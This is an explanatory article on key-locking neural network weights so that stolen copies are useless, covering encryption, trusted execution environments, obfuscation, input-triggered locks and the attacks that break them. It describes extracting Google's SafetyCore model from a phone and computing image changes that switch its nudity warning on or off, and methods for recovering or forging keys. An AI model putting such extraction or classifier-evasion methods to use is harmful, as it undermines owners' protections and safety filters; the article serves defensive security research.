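# Key-locked AI models: making stolen weights useless without a secret

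## Model weights, keys and trusted hardware

A key-locked AI model is a neural network that its owner has altered so that its stored files work properly only with a secret key. The owner keeps the key away from the files, on another server or inside a protected part of a chip, so someone who copies only the files should get a nearly useless model. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides defences against model theft into reactive and proactive ones. Key locks are proactive defences, which keep unauthorised users from getting good results at all. Reactive defences include watermarks, which an owner can use later to prove where a suspicious copy came from.

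A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and they are expensive to produce. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million, according to figures cited in a study on securing AI models by the research organisation RAND (2024).

### What is in the file

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and hands the result to the next layer, and in most layers the main step is multiplication by a matrix. With $x$ for the incoming list and $W$ for the matrix, the layer computes $y = xW$. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs:

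$$x = (1, 2), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first output is $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$ and the second is $1 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 4 = 8$. The layer then applies a simple fixed nonlinear function to each output, such as the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the results to the next layer.

The entries of $W$ are the weights. A training program sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that lowers the loss, a number the developers define to measure how wrong the network's outputs are. After training, the weights stay fixed. Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, which fill 8 gigabytes at one byte each (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *TZ-LLM*). RAND put the size of the largest models of 2024 in the terabytes.

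A stolen model file is easier to reuse than a stolen program would be to take apart. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that the file holds only a description of the layers and their weights, while a separate program, the inference engine, does the arithmetic. A handful of engines dominate, and most are open source, so a thief needs little beyond the file. RAND lists computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, as the other requirements. It estimated that the computing power would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the shape of the weights. RAND also counts at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The candidates are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company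 Mistral in early 2024.

A thief can also fine-tune a stolen model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of data. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. If a lock merely spoils the weights, a thief with some data may be able to repair them this way. Many companies also build their own products by fine-tuning a model that anyone can download. This is a serious problem for lock designers, because a thief can download the same public model and have one closely related to the stolen model without breaking the lock.

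### Encryption and the moment of use

The obvious way to protect model weights is to encrypt the file. With a modern cipher, a thief without the key learns little more than the file's size, and encryption doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. RAND expects best-effort encryption of weights even at the lowest of its five security levels, which is meant to stop amateurs. From the second level up, it also expects the owner to keep all keys in a dedicated management system. Encryption fully protects a file stored on disk as long as the key is safe elsewhere.

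Encrypted weights are exposed when the model runs, because an ordinary chip needs the actual entries of $W$ to compute $xW$. The software therefore decrypts them into memory, and anyone who can read that memory can copy them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, would avoid this step, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, judge it often too slow for language models that have to answer promptly.

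*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) reports the best-known early tests of model protection on phones. It ran 29 apps with protected models and extracted usable models from 18 of them, using an attack it calls unsophisticated. Many apps left the decrypted weights in memory and did not erase them before freeing the memory. Another 41% of the machine-learning apps in the study had no protection at all, according to the summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025).

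Reading memory is not always easy, though. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a larger study of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models. Methods for extracting models from memory worked on the researchers' test bench but frequently failed on real apps. This is some comfort to developers, but the obstacles were tedious engineering problems, which a thief can pay to solve if the target is valuable enough.

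Key locks are an attempt to close the gap. The owner alters the weights in such a way that they can stay altered while the chip multiplies by them. The toy layer above is enough to show the idea. Suppose the owner swaps the two rows of $W$ and keeps the swap secret. A thief who feeds in $(1, 2)$ now gets $(7, 4)$ instead of $(5, 8)$, and every later layer works from the wrong numbers. Someone who knows about the swap feeds in $(2, 1)$ and gets $(5, 8)$ as before. The correct weights never have to appear in memory in their original order. (With two rows a thief would simply try both orders; real matrices have thousands.)

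### The file thief and the device holder

The difficulty of building a good lock depends a great deal on what the thief has access to. A file thief has copied the locked weights but has no machine on which the key is in use. A device holder controls such a machine, with the key sealed in a protected part of it. *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction between "model-level" attackers, who access the stored model, and "execution-level" attackers, who watch it run.

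The intruders at Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, were in the position of file thieves. In early October 2026 they used the company's internal credentials to get into a number of customer accounts, and in November Fireworks confirmed that for a limited set of them the breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) adds that the incomplete models included weights, and that the company's first notice had reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets.

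A file thief of this sort sees a set of matrices and perhaps a configuration file. The thief has no running system to watch, but can work on the copy for any length of time and with any amount of hardware. The Fireworks notice mentions "secrets", which Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, explains are the confidential strings that let people and programs log in to systems. If a customer had locked a model but left the key among these secrets, or left a login that opened the key store, the lock would have achieved nothing.

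Someone who holds a phone can extract a model from it, as researchers did with SafetyCore, a Google service that checks images for nudity on Android devices so that private pictures never go to a server. Guyomard and colleagues, who work for Skyld AI, a company that sells protection for such models, found the network on a Pixel 6 by searching the service's files for "TFL3", which marks a common model format. Its weights had been rounded to small integers to save space. This rounding does not protect them, because the file also contains the scale $s$ and zero point $z$ needed to recover each weight approximately as $s \cdot (w_q - z)$, where $w_q$ is the stored integer. The researchers then built a working copy and used it to compute slight changes to an image that switch the nudity warning on or off.

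SafetyCore's model was neither key-locked nor encrypted. Guyomard and colleagues add that encryption would not have stopped an attacker with privileged access to the phone, who could attach a tool to the function that loads the model and save the weights as they load. If the model were key-locked, an attacker who did this would get altered weights and could not reach the key. But they could still run the model on any input, as often as they liked, and read every number that passes through the unprotected parts of the device. Saini and colleagues assume this attacker can also change those numbers in transit and observe the effect. Someone who has stolen only the model file can do none of this, so a lock that stops file thieves may still fail on a customer's phone.

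### Surrogates, black boxes and white boxes

Neither thief has to recover the original weights exactly. The usual aim is a surrogate, a copy that does the same job about as well. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. The attacker starts with a public model of a suitable architecture and copies in whatever weights the victim's device exposes. The attacker then sends inputs to the protected model, collects its answers and fine-tunes the surrogate to match them. In the paper's tests, the attacker's query limit is less than 1% of the number of examples in the victim's training data.

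How good the surrogate gets depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and receive outputs, like a customer of an online service. Zhang and colleagues use the two extremes as baselines. Their white-box attacker has all the weights unprotected, and their black-box attacker sees only the final label from a completely sealed model (such as "cat", with no confidence score). Across their experiments, the white-box attacker's accuracy was 4.24 times that of the black-box attacker, which gives a rough idea of how much a lock could protect.

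The black-box figure is also a limit on what any lock can do. Every answer a model gives reveals something about it, and Jiang and colleagues point out that thieves use such answers to build imitations of online services. At best, a lock leaves a thief who has the weights no better off than a thief who can only query the model.

### Trusted execution environments

When a device is in hostile hands, the key is usually kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the processor designed to prevent the machine's owner and operating system from reading its contents. Intel, AMD and Arm all make them. In TrustZone, Arm's version, which is common in phones, the processor switches between a secure and a non-secure state, and a hardware controller blocks every access from the non-secure state to certain regions of memory. Android or Linux runs in the non-secure state,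 so even someone with full control of the operating system should be unable to read those regions, provided the TEE itself has no flaw.

Running the whole model inside the TEE would protect it without a lock, but it would be slow. The weights would be encrypted on disk and readable only within the TEE, leaving the device holder with black-box access. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that a TEE on an ordinary processor lacks the throughput of a graphics chip (GPU) for matrix multiplication, and that protecting memory and moving data in and out add overhead. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 50 times, citing the work on Slalom, a 2018 system.

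Wang and colleagues give more recent and more detailed measurements from a small Arm board of roughly the kind that powers a phone. They ran Llama-3-8B inside TrustZone on the main processor alone. Getting the model ready took 11.6 seconds. Decrypting the weights took only 0.9 seconds of that, and clearing a large enough stretch of memory took much longer, because the weights fill 8 gigabytes on a device that has at most 24. The processor then needed 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens. The board's neural processing unit, a chip built for this arithmetic, does that step 12.5 times as fast, but it normally sits outside the TEE. Doing without that chip therefore added far more time than decryption did.

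Wang and colleagues respond by letting the TEE use the neural processing unit some of the time. Some newer GPUs have their own protection, although Saini and colleagues describe practical adoption of such hardware as still limited. The more common compromise is to keep the key and a little of the calculation in the TEE and run the heavy multiplications on the fast chip outside it. The device holder can read everything on that chip, so any private weights sent there must be disguised. Researchers have designed many of the key locks of recent years for this situation.

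### Only the key is secret

A protection scheme must stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Saini and colleagues follow it by assuming an attacker who knows the model's complete architecture and every detail of the protection scheme, and lacks only the secrets inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

A company could perhaps keep its method secret for a while, but RAND regards an architecture as harder to protect than the weights themselves, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees need to know it. A leaked key is also far easier to replace than a leaked design that already runs on a million phones. The app tests in *Mind Your Weight(s)* show how the damage can spread. Other apps used the same models and protection techniques as the 18 that failed, so 347 apps were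 affected in all.

The principle also implies that a lock isn't safe just because it has many possible keys. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, far too many to try by hand, but people can solve it with a pencil because the replacement for a common letter appears just as often as the original. Locked weights have a similar weakness. A chip must still be able to multiply by them and produce a result that the key holder can turn into the right answer, so some of the original structure usually survives, and a thief who finds it may not need to guess the key.

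## What would make stolen weights useless

A key-locked model should work as well with the key as it did before it was locked, and it should work badly without the key. A thief should also have no easy way to turn the locked weights back into a working model. Owners can check the first two properties by running the model with and without the key. Resistance to recovery is much harder to establish, because it depends on everything a thief might try.

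Changing very few weights can make a network fail. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changed 275 of the more than 11 million weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and kept the original values and their positions in a TEE. Accuracy on a ten-class image test fell to 10%, the same as guessing. But the thief's file still holds more than 99.99% of the original weights, and with them almost everything the owner paid for in training. How well a lock like this protects the model therefore depends on how hard it is to repair the other 275 weights.

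Jiang and colleagues include robustness among their criteria for protection schemes, along with good results for authorised users, poor results for others and keys that nobody can forge. They want a scheme to withstand diverse attacks, which leaves open how much a lock has to withstand. The natural yardstick is the black-box baseline, or what a thief with some budget $B$ of data, queries and computing power could do without stealing anything. Writing $\widetilde W$ for the locked weights, a good lock should give

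$$\text{best accuracy from } \widetilde W \text{ and } B \;\approx\; \text{best accuracy from } B \text{ alone.}$$

If a thief ends up with a model that is right 70% of the time, the lock worked if the thief could have reached 70% on the same budget without the stolen weights. If the thief could have reached only 50% without them, the weights were worth stealing.

### Four borderline cases

Encrypting the file meets the definition against a file thief, who would have to break the cipher, but encryption alone fails against a device holder, who can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Calling something a key lock therefore makes little sense without specifying which thief it is meant to stop.

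A watermark doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen model, and Jiang and colleagues want a watermarked model's performance to be indistinguishable from the original's. To identify a stolen copy, the owner looks for the mark in its weights or sends it prepared inputs that draw telltale answers. The owner needs a suspect and an authority to take the evidence to, so a thief who runs the model in private has little to fear. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts watermarks under "attribution and accountability" and model locks under control of exposure, and notes a shortage of proactive defences for models. An owner could reasonably use both watermarks and locks.

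Licence checks in the surrounding software are easier to mistake for key locks. Suppose the program that loads a model first checks with a server whether the user has paid. An honest user without a licence can't run the model. But the weights file is the ordinary one, and a thief can load it into an open-source inference engine that contains no such check, so recovering the model takes no extra work. Jiang and colleagues distinguish authenticating access to a model from entangling its usability with the right to use it, and a key lock has to do the second.

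A language model trained to answer well only after a password comes closer to making stolen weights useless. The check is in the weights, so a thief can't remove it by deleting a line of code. But the ability to answer well is in the same weights, and only experiments can show whether a little fine-tuning brings it out without the password, which would mean the lock has failed.

### The case for locking, in four premises

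The argument that locked weights are useless to a thief needs four premises:

1. The thief doesn't get the key along with the weights.
2. The locked copy doesn't do its job without the key.
3. Turning the locked copy into a working model costs about as much as getting one without the stolen weights.
4. This remains true when the thief knows exactly how the lock works.

Keeping the key from a thief is difficult because the key and weights have to come together, in some form, whenever someone uses the model. An intruder who can copy weights from a running system may well be able to reach whatever unlocks them, and the Fireworks intruders got to customers' secrets and incomplete models in the same breach. Research on locks often leaves this problem out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, exclude hardware attacks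 on the TEE, although they cite several that extracted weights by disturbing memory or watching traffic between chips. The best reply is that a key can be just a few hundred bits, which are far easier to put in a chip designed never to release them than terabytes of weights.

Whether a locked copy is useless depends on what its user wants from it. A classifier does only one task, so if its accuracy falls to chance on one test, that is decent evidence that the copy is useless. A language model has thousands of uses, and a copy that fails an exam might still sort email well enough. This is probably the easiest objection to answer, because an owner can test more tasks and alter more weights, and an error in an early layer tends to spread through all the later ones.

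The cost of recovery is a more serious matter, because the thief rarely starts from nothing. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, the thief can compare each locked matrix with its public counterpart to look for how the owner changed it. The public model also makes it cheaper to build a rival without any theft, so the stolen weights are worth less. For a model with no public ancestor, the alternative to theft may be to spend what the owner spent on training, and the weights are then useless to the thief only if recovery costs a comparable amount. A lock that takes a million dollars to break is enough for a model that a competitor could imitate for half a million, but not for GPT-4, which cost far more to train.

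And nobody can try every attack that a well-informed thief might invent. Zhou and colleagues complain that the designers of each new scheme show that "a handful of obvious inversions" fail and then declare it secure. TaylorMLP, a 2024 method for releasing weights that anyone can run but only slowly, shows how badly this can go. It has no key, so it isn't a key lock, but its designers also meant to prevent recovery of the weights. In place of each weight $w$, the released file holds a series of products of the form

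$$w \cdot \frac{f^{(n)}(z)}{n!},$$

where $f^{(n)}$ is the $n$th derivative of a known function and $z$ is a hidden number. Dividing one product by another cancels $w$ and leaves an equation in which $z$ is the only unknown. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, attacked TaylorMLP versions of six language models and recovered at least 99.76% of the protected weights to within 1%. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the attack on it took under ten minutes and cost 22 cents.

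Yang and colleagues want designers to prove that their locks are secure the way cryptographers do, by showing that anyone who could break the lock could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have studied for years and believe to be hard. Without such a proof, confidence in a lock depends on how skilled and persistent the people who tried to break it were.

### The recovery game

Cryptographers usually define security as a game between an attacker and a system, with exact rules about what the attacker knows and what counts as winning. Zhou and colleagues give such a game for locked models on a customer's device. The owner fine-tunes a public model into a private "victim" model, locks it and deploys it. The attacker, who owns the device, has:

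- the architecture, the public ancestor and a full description of the locking scheme;
- up to $B$ labelled examples of the task, which in the experiments means at most 1% of the original training set;
- up to $T$ differently locked views of the weights, since the owner changes the keys from time to time, with the input $X$, the locked matrix $\widetilde W$ and the product $X\widetilde W$ for every layer that runs outside the TEE;
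- the model's ordinary outputs.

The original weights, the private training data, the keys and everything inside the TEE stay hidden. The attacker can use any polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one whose running time doesn't explode as the problem grows) and can choose later inputs in the light of earlier results. The attacker then hands over a surrogate $\widehat M$ and wins if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\widehat M) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{victim}}) - \delta,$$

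where both models take the same test. Zhou and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.05, so the surrogate has to come within five percentage points of the victim.

A file thief would play a harder version of this game, with only one view of the weights and no inputs or products to watch. But the game's attacker can only watch, while the attacker that Saini and colleagues assume can also change numbers as they pass through the device. A lock could therefore be secure in the game and still be broken on a real phone.

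An attacker wins the game by producing a working surrogate, even if its weights are far from the originals. Yang and colleagues define another game in which the attacker must recover the weights, but they consider security in that game too weak to be useful in practice. They also define a much stricter game, in which the attacker receives two models trained on the same data, plus a locked version of one of them, and has to work out which model was locked. If no attacker can do better than chance, the locked version reveals nothing that would distinguish the two models.

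Simple reordering fails this stricter test. Swapping the rows of the toy matrix in the previous section leaves the entries 0, 1, 3 and 4 unchanged, so anyone with two candidate matrices can identify the original by sorting the numbers. But a thief without those candidates can't get a working model this way. The accuracy game is useful because it separates leaks that a thief can exploit from leaks that are only detectable.

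One successful attack shows that a lock is bad. A failed attack shows much less, because the game covers every polynomial-time algorithm and the experimenter has tried only one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their proposed lock only with their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new design, and they don't claim that the lock is secure in general.

### Accuracy relative to the black-box baseline

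Winning by the five-point rule is all or nothing, and a thief can get a good deal of value without winning. Zhou and colleagues therefore also divide the surrogate's accuracy by that of a black-box attacker, who fine-tunes the public ancestor on the same small dataset and ignores the locked weights:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{surrogate})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{black-box attacker})}$$

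For example, they tested BERT-Base, a small language model from Google, on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The black-box attacker scored 45.80%, while a white-box attacker with the unprotected weights scored 84.67%. If we take the white-box score as the victim's accuracy, a surrogate needs 79.67% to win, and complete theft gives a relative accuracy of $84.67 / 45.80 = 1.85$.

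Now suppose a thief's surrogate reaches 60%. Its relative accuracy is 1.31, and it loses the game by almost 20 points. But the thief has gained 14 of the 39 points between the two baselines from the locked weights. An owner who reported only that the attack had failed would leave out this important gain.

A relative accuracy below 1 means that the thief would have done better without the locked weights. Zhou and colleagues applied six locking methods to ten combinations of model and task. The locked copies averaged about 40% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the black-box attacker and 91% for the white-box attacker. Every method passed the simple test that the model fails without the key, but the paper's own attack raised the average accuracy to about 90% for each method.

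The ratio is hard to compare across models. On the same sentence task, the black-box attacker reached 72.36% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model from Alibaba, and the white-box attacker reached 91.41%, so complete theft gives a relative accuracy of only 1.26. For BERT-Base, 1.26 would mean a surrogate at about 58%, which is far from a successful attack. On a task with two possible answers, where guessing already scores 50%, the ratio can hardly exceed 2. It's better to look at both baselines than at the ratio alone. The black-box score is only the best that someone managed, so a half-hearted attempt makes the stolen weights look more valuable than they are.

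### Calculating with encrypted weights

Strong protection is easy to design if speed doesn't matter. An owner could add a matrix $R$ of random numbers to $W$ and let the fast chip compute $X(W + R)$. The TEE would then have to subtract $XR$ to get the right answer. If every entry of $R$ is random, computing $XR$ is as much work as computing $XW$, so the TEE might as well have done the original calculation. Zhou and colleagues call this "self-defeating". Practical locks use masks and reorderings with a simple structure that makes them quick to undo, but attackers look for that structure. Cryptography offers two ways to avoid this compromise, but both are very slow.

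With homomorphic encryption, the result of a calculation on encrypted numbers is also encrypted, so only the key holder can read it. If certain lattice problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers generally assume, whoever runs the calculation learns nothing about the encrypted numbers.

Work on language models mostly uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to hide the customer's prompt from the company running the model. In the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, the customer holds the key and the server holds the weights unencrypted, so someone who broke into the server could steal a working model.

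To lock the model, the owner would have to encrypt the weights. A thief could still run the model, but its answers would come out encrypted. This would be a true key lock, and breaking it would mean breaking the encryption. However, someone with the key would have to decrypt every answer for legitimate users, taking care not to decrypt the weights themselves, which a thief could submit as if they were an answer.

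The calculation can be accurate. *Cerium* (2025) reports 69.3% on a language test for an encrypted run of BERT-Base, the same as without encryption. But it is very slow. The encryption scheme can only add and multiply, so programmers have to approximate a network's other functions with polynomials. An encrypted number can also go through only a limited number of multiplications before the computer has to refresh it with a slow step called bootstrapping.

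Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. This was 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method on the same hardware. Writing an answer is slower, because the model has to run again for each new token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, down from 4,715 before optimisation. For Llama-3-8B, it projects 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token with a short text and a cache of earlier results. At that rate, the bootstrapping for a 100-token answer would take nearly two days.

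Encrypting the weights as well would require even more computation. After the first layer, the computer would have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Researchers are quickly making encrypted inference more efficient, but *TurboFHE* (2026), a system that spreads the work over several GPUs, still describes it as computationally intensive and memory demanding.

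### Obfuscated programs

Program obfuscation scrambles a program so that anyone can run it on ordinary inputs and get ordinary outputs, while its inner workings stay hidden. Ideally, someone holding the scrambled program would learn no more than someone who could only send it queries. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *Obfuscation* that researchers proved in 2001 that this ideal is impossible in general. Anyone who has a program's code can do things that someone limited to queries can't, such as giving the program its own code as input.

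Cryptographers settled for a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts an impractically slow way to achieve this, which is to search through every program up to the original's size in a fixed order and output the first one that does the same job. Two equivalent programs of the same size then produce the identical result, so it can't reveal which one the owner started with. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof that efficient iO nonetheless hides as much as any obfuscation can.

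Obfuscation alone doesn't lock a model. A thief can still copy the scrambled program and run it, but can't inspect the weights or fine-tune them easily. To lock the model, the owner also has to put a key check inside the program before scrambling it. Unlike the licence check above, this check is hidden, so the thief can't find it and remove it.

In principle, iO can lock a model so that a thief without the key can't even tell whether the stolen file contains one. The owner picks a random key $k$ and computes $y = G(k)$, where $G$ is a public function that stretches a random string into one twice as long that still looks random. The program contains $y$ and the model, and it answers a request only if the user supplies a key $k'$ with $G(k') = y$. A thief who doesn't know $k$ can't tell $y$ from a truly random string. If $y$ were truly random, almost certainly no key would fit, and the program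 would refuse every request. A program of the same size with no model in it could behave in exactly the same way, and iO makes the scrambled versions of those two programs indistinguishable.

A thief without the key learns as little from an encrypted file as from an obfuscated model. The advantage of obfuscation is that a customer with the key can run the model without the original weights ever appearing in memory, and nobody has to decrypt the answers. The customer could still give the file and the key to someone else.

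No one can do this for a neural network of any useful size. Buterin calls the running time of the most rigorous methods "literally galactic", meaning longer than the lifetime of the universe. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a faster method, but it relies on newer assumptions, including one introduced in the paper itself. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Buterin describes this method's running time as "planetary", which is shorter but still infeasible.

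The team behind Diamond iO has produced some working code. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, in the cryptography newsletter Zero Knowledge, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-line table could describe everything it does. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target for the third quarter of 2026 of 64 input bits, enough for only three tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary.

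## Locks opened by something in the input

An owner can tie a model to a key by training it to work only on inputs that carry the key. This is much easier than building an obfuscated program, which would contain a key check that nobody could find. It needs no special hardware, but the file stores the weights in working form. Someone who steals the file therefore has a complete model and lacks only the right kind of input, which they can try to guess, forge or make unnecessary.

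### Scrambled images

MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, scramble every image before the network sees it, both in training and in use. They ran many of their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. The procedure is short:

1. Cut the image into blocks, for instance of 4 × 4 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a block contains 48 numbers.
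2. Rearrange the 48 numbers in a secret order, which is the key. Every block gets the same order.
3. Put the blocks back in their places and train the network on the result.

Scrambling moves values only within their block, so a photograph keeps its coarse layout, and the network learns to classify the scrambled images. A customer with the key scrambles each new image in the same way. In another version, the owner keeps the values in order and inverts about half of the 48 in each block, replacing $v$ with $255 - v$. The key specifies which values to invert.

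An unprotected ResNet-18 classified 95.45% of the test images correctly. With inversion in 4 × 4 blocks, a locked one got 93.41% with the right key and 12.67% with a wrong key, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Reordering did slightly worse, with 92.58% for the right key and 20.23% for a wrong one. Larger blocks allow more keys, but reordering within 16 × 16 blocks cut accuracy with the right key to 77%. Inversion in blocks of that size has $2^{768}$ possible keys, but wrong keys still gave 88% accuracy on average.

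A thief with some labelled images can use them to guide the search for a key. MaungMaung and Kiya start from a random key, swap two of its entries, keep the swap if accuracy rises and go on to the next pair. A key with 48 entries has only 1,128 pairs. The search can work because a partly correct key restores some of the model's accuracy, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher is useless. Accuracy reached only 26% against reordering and 37% against inversion, but it reached 81% against a third version, in which the owner encrypts the selected values.

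The same two researchers then moved the scrambling inside the network. In AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, the key reorders the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Near the end of the network there are 2048! possible orders, a number with thousands of digits, but the search still found a key that gave 89.30% accuracy, against 95.21% for the real one. Fine-tuning on 100 images gave 87%. The late layers probably receive numbers that already separate the classes well, so scrambling them does little damage. A lock right after the first layer resisted both attacks better, with 20% accuracy after the key search and 69% after fine-tuning on 1,000 images.

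Fine-tuning also weakens the original version of the lock. When the network locked by reordering was fine-tuned on 10,000 images (a fifth of the training set) with a key chosen by the thief, its accuracy recovered to 86%. MaungMaung and Kiya call the lock robust because this is below the owner's 92.58%. The more useful comparison would be with the black-box baseline, which here is a network trained on those 10,000 images alone.

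### M-LOCK

M-LOCK leaves the image alone except for a small mark. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, divide a labelled training set in half. They add a "certificate", a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, to the images in one half and keep their correct labels. The other half gets no mark and wrong labels. A network trained on both learns to classify marked images correctly and unmarked ones wrongly. (Non-transferable learning can use an authorised patch in a similar way.)

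On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network was right 98.32% of the time with the certificate and 8.85% without it. An ordinary network scored 98.45%, so the lock barely reduced accuracy for the customer. The locked network's figures come from a version that gives unmarked images a single wrong label. A version that gives random wrong labels also worked on MNIST, but it still let a thief identify German traffic signs with 49% accuracy.

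Another version labels each unmarked digit as the next one up, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Accuracy without the certificate falls to 0.11%, far below the 10% or so that guessing would give. A network can be wrong this reliably only if it recognises the digits, so a thief who subtracts one from every answer should get nearly all the accuracy back.

The certificate is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees a marked image can paste the same pixels into another. Ren and colleagues rejected a design with one good network, one bad network and a detector to choose between them, because a thief could keep just the good one. Training a single network to do both jobs makes the division less obvious, but it doesn't guarantee that the two behaviours are hard to separate.

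### Passports and their forgery

Passports were first meant to settle disputes over ownership. A thief can often forge a second watermark for a stolen model and then claim to own it. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) wanted a mark that would ruin the model's accuracy if someone presented a forged one, which also makes the mark a lock.

Each layer of an image network applies a set of small filters and produces one grid of numbers, or channel, per filter. A normalisation step then multiplies each channel by a scale factor $\gamma$ and adds a bias $\beta$. An ordinary model file contains these factors. In a passport layer, the network calculates them from the filter weights $W$ and a secret passport $s$, which can be a set of features taken from a private image:

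$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * s_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * s_\beta)$$

The star means applying the filters to the passport as if it were an image, and Avg averages the result. With the wrong passport, every channel gets the wrong scale and bias.

Fan and colleagues reported that forged passports badly reduce accuracy, and *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (2020) reported the same for an improved version. But when MaungMaung and Kiya compared their lock with passports, they listed 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a reverse-engineered passport and 94.62% for the real one, which already gave some reason to doubt those reports.

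*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows how to close most of that gap. A thief only needs values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that work, not the passport itself, and a layer of ResNet-18 has at most 512 of each, one per channel. The thief can also tell which layers to attack, because their factors are missing from the file. But scale factors rarely change sign during training, so they tend to get stuck. Chen and colleagues therefore run all of a layer's scale factors through a tiny two-layer network and add its output to the originals, which makes it easier for a factor to cross zero. They train only this network and the factors, leaving the stolen weights unchanged.

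They tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers that sorted images into 100 classes. The model scored 75.05% with the owner's passport. With 1,000 images, 2% of the training data, the attack reached 70.12%, while adjusting the factors directly gave 53.91%. The thief doesn't need the owner's images. In a ten-class test, 10,000 similar pictures that the owner had never used brought the model to 92.17%, compared with 93.12% for the genuine passport. More than 90% of the forged scale factors had the opposite sign to the owner's, so quite different passports can unlock the same model. The attack was less effective on a harder set of 256 classes, where it reached 47.85%, compared with 55.43% for the genuine passport.

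Chen and colleagues suggest putting passport layers in random places chosen by a secret key. A thief would then have to find these layers, but could still relearn the few missing numbers.

### Locking without retraining

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock made by editing a small number of weights in a finished image model, with no training data or retraining. The method replaces one filter in an early layer with a random one, called the detector. Ordinary images barely trigger the detector, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost never close to the direction of a natural input. The owner then calculates a small patch of pixels that triggers it strongly, and a customer pastes this patch into the corner of each image.

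The damage happens in the last layer, which gives every possible class a score and adds a stored bias $b$ to those scores. The owner replaces $b$ with a random vector $r$, so the scores come out wrong. A chain of edited filters carries the detector's signal, which has strength $a$ when the patch is present, to the last layer. There it meets a new column of weights

$$d = \frac{b - r}{a}.$$

With the patch, the layer adds $a \cdot d + r = b$, and the model works as before. Without it, the signal is zero and the layer adds only $r$.

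The method worked on two image classifiers and two object detectors, and the unlocked models performed close to the originals. It is also practical for an owner with many customers, because each can have a different patch for the same base model. (For models that look for small objects, a variant spreads the signal through a block that averages over the whole image.)

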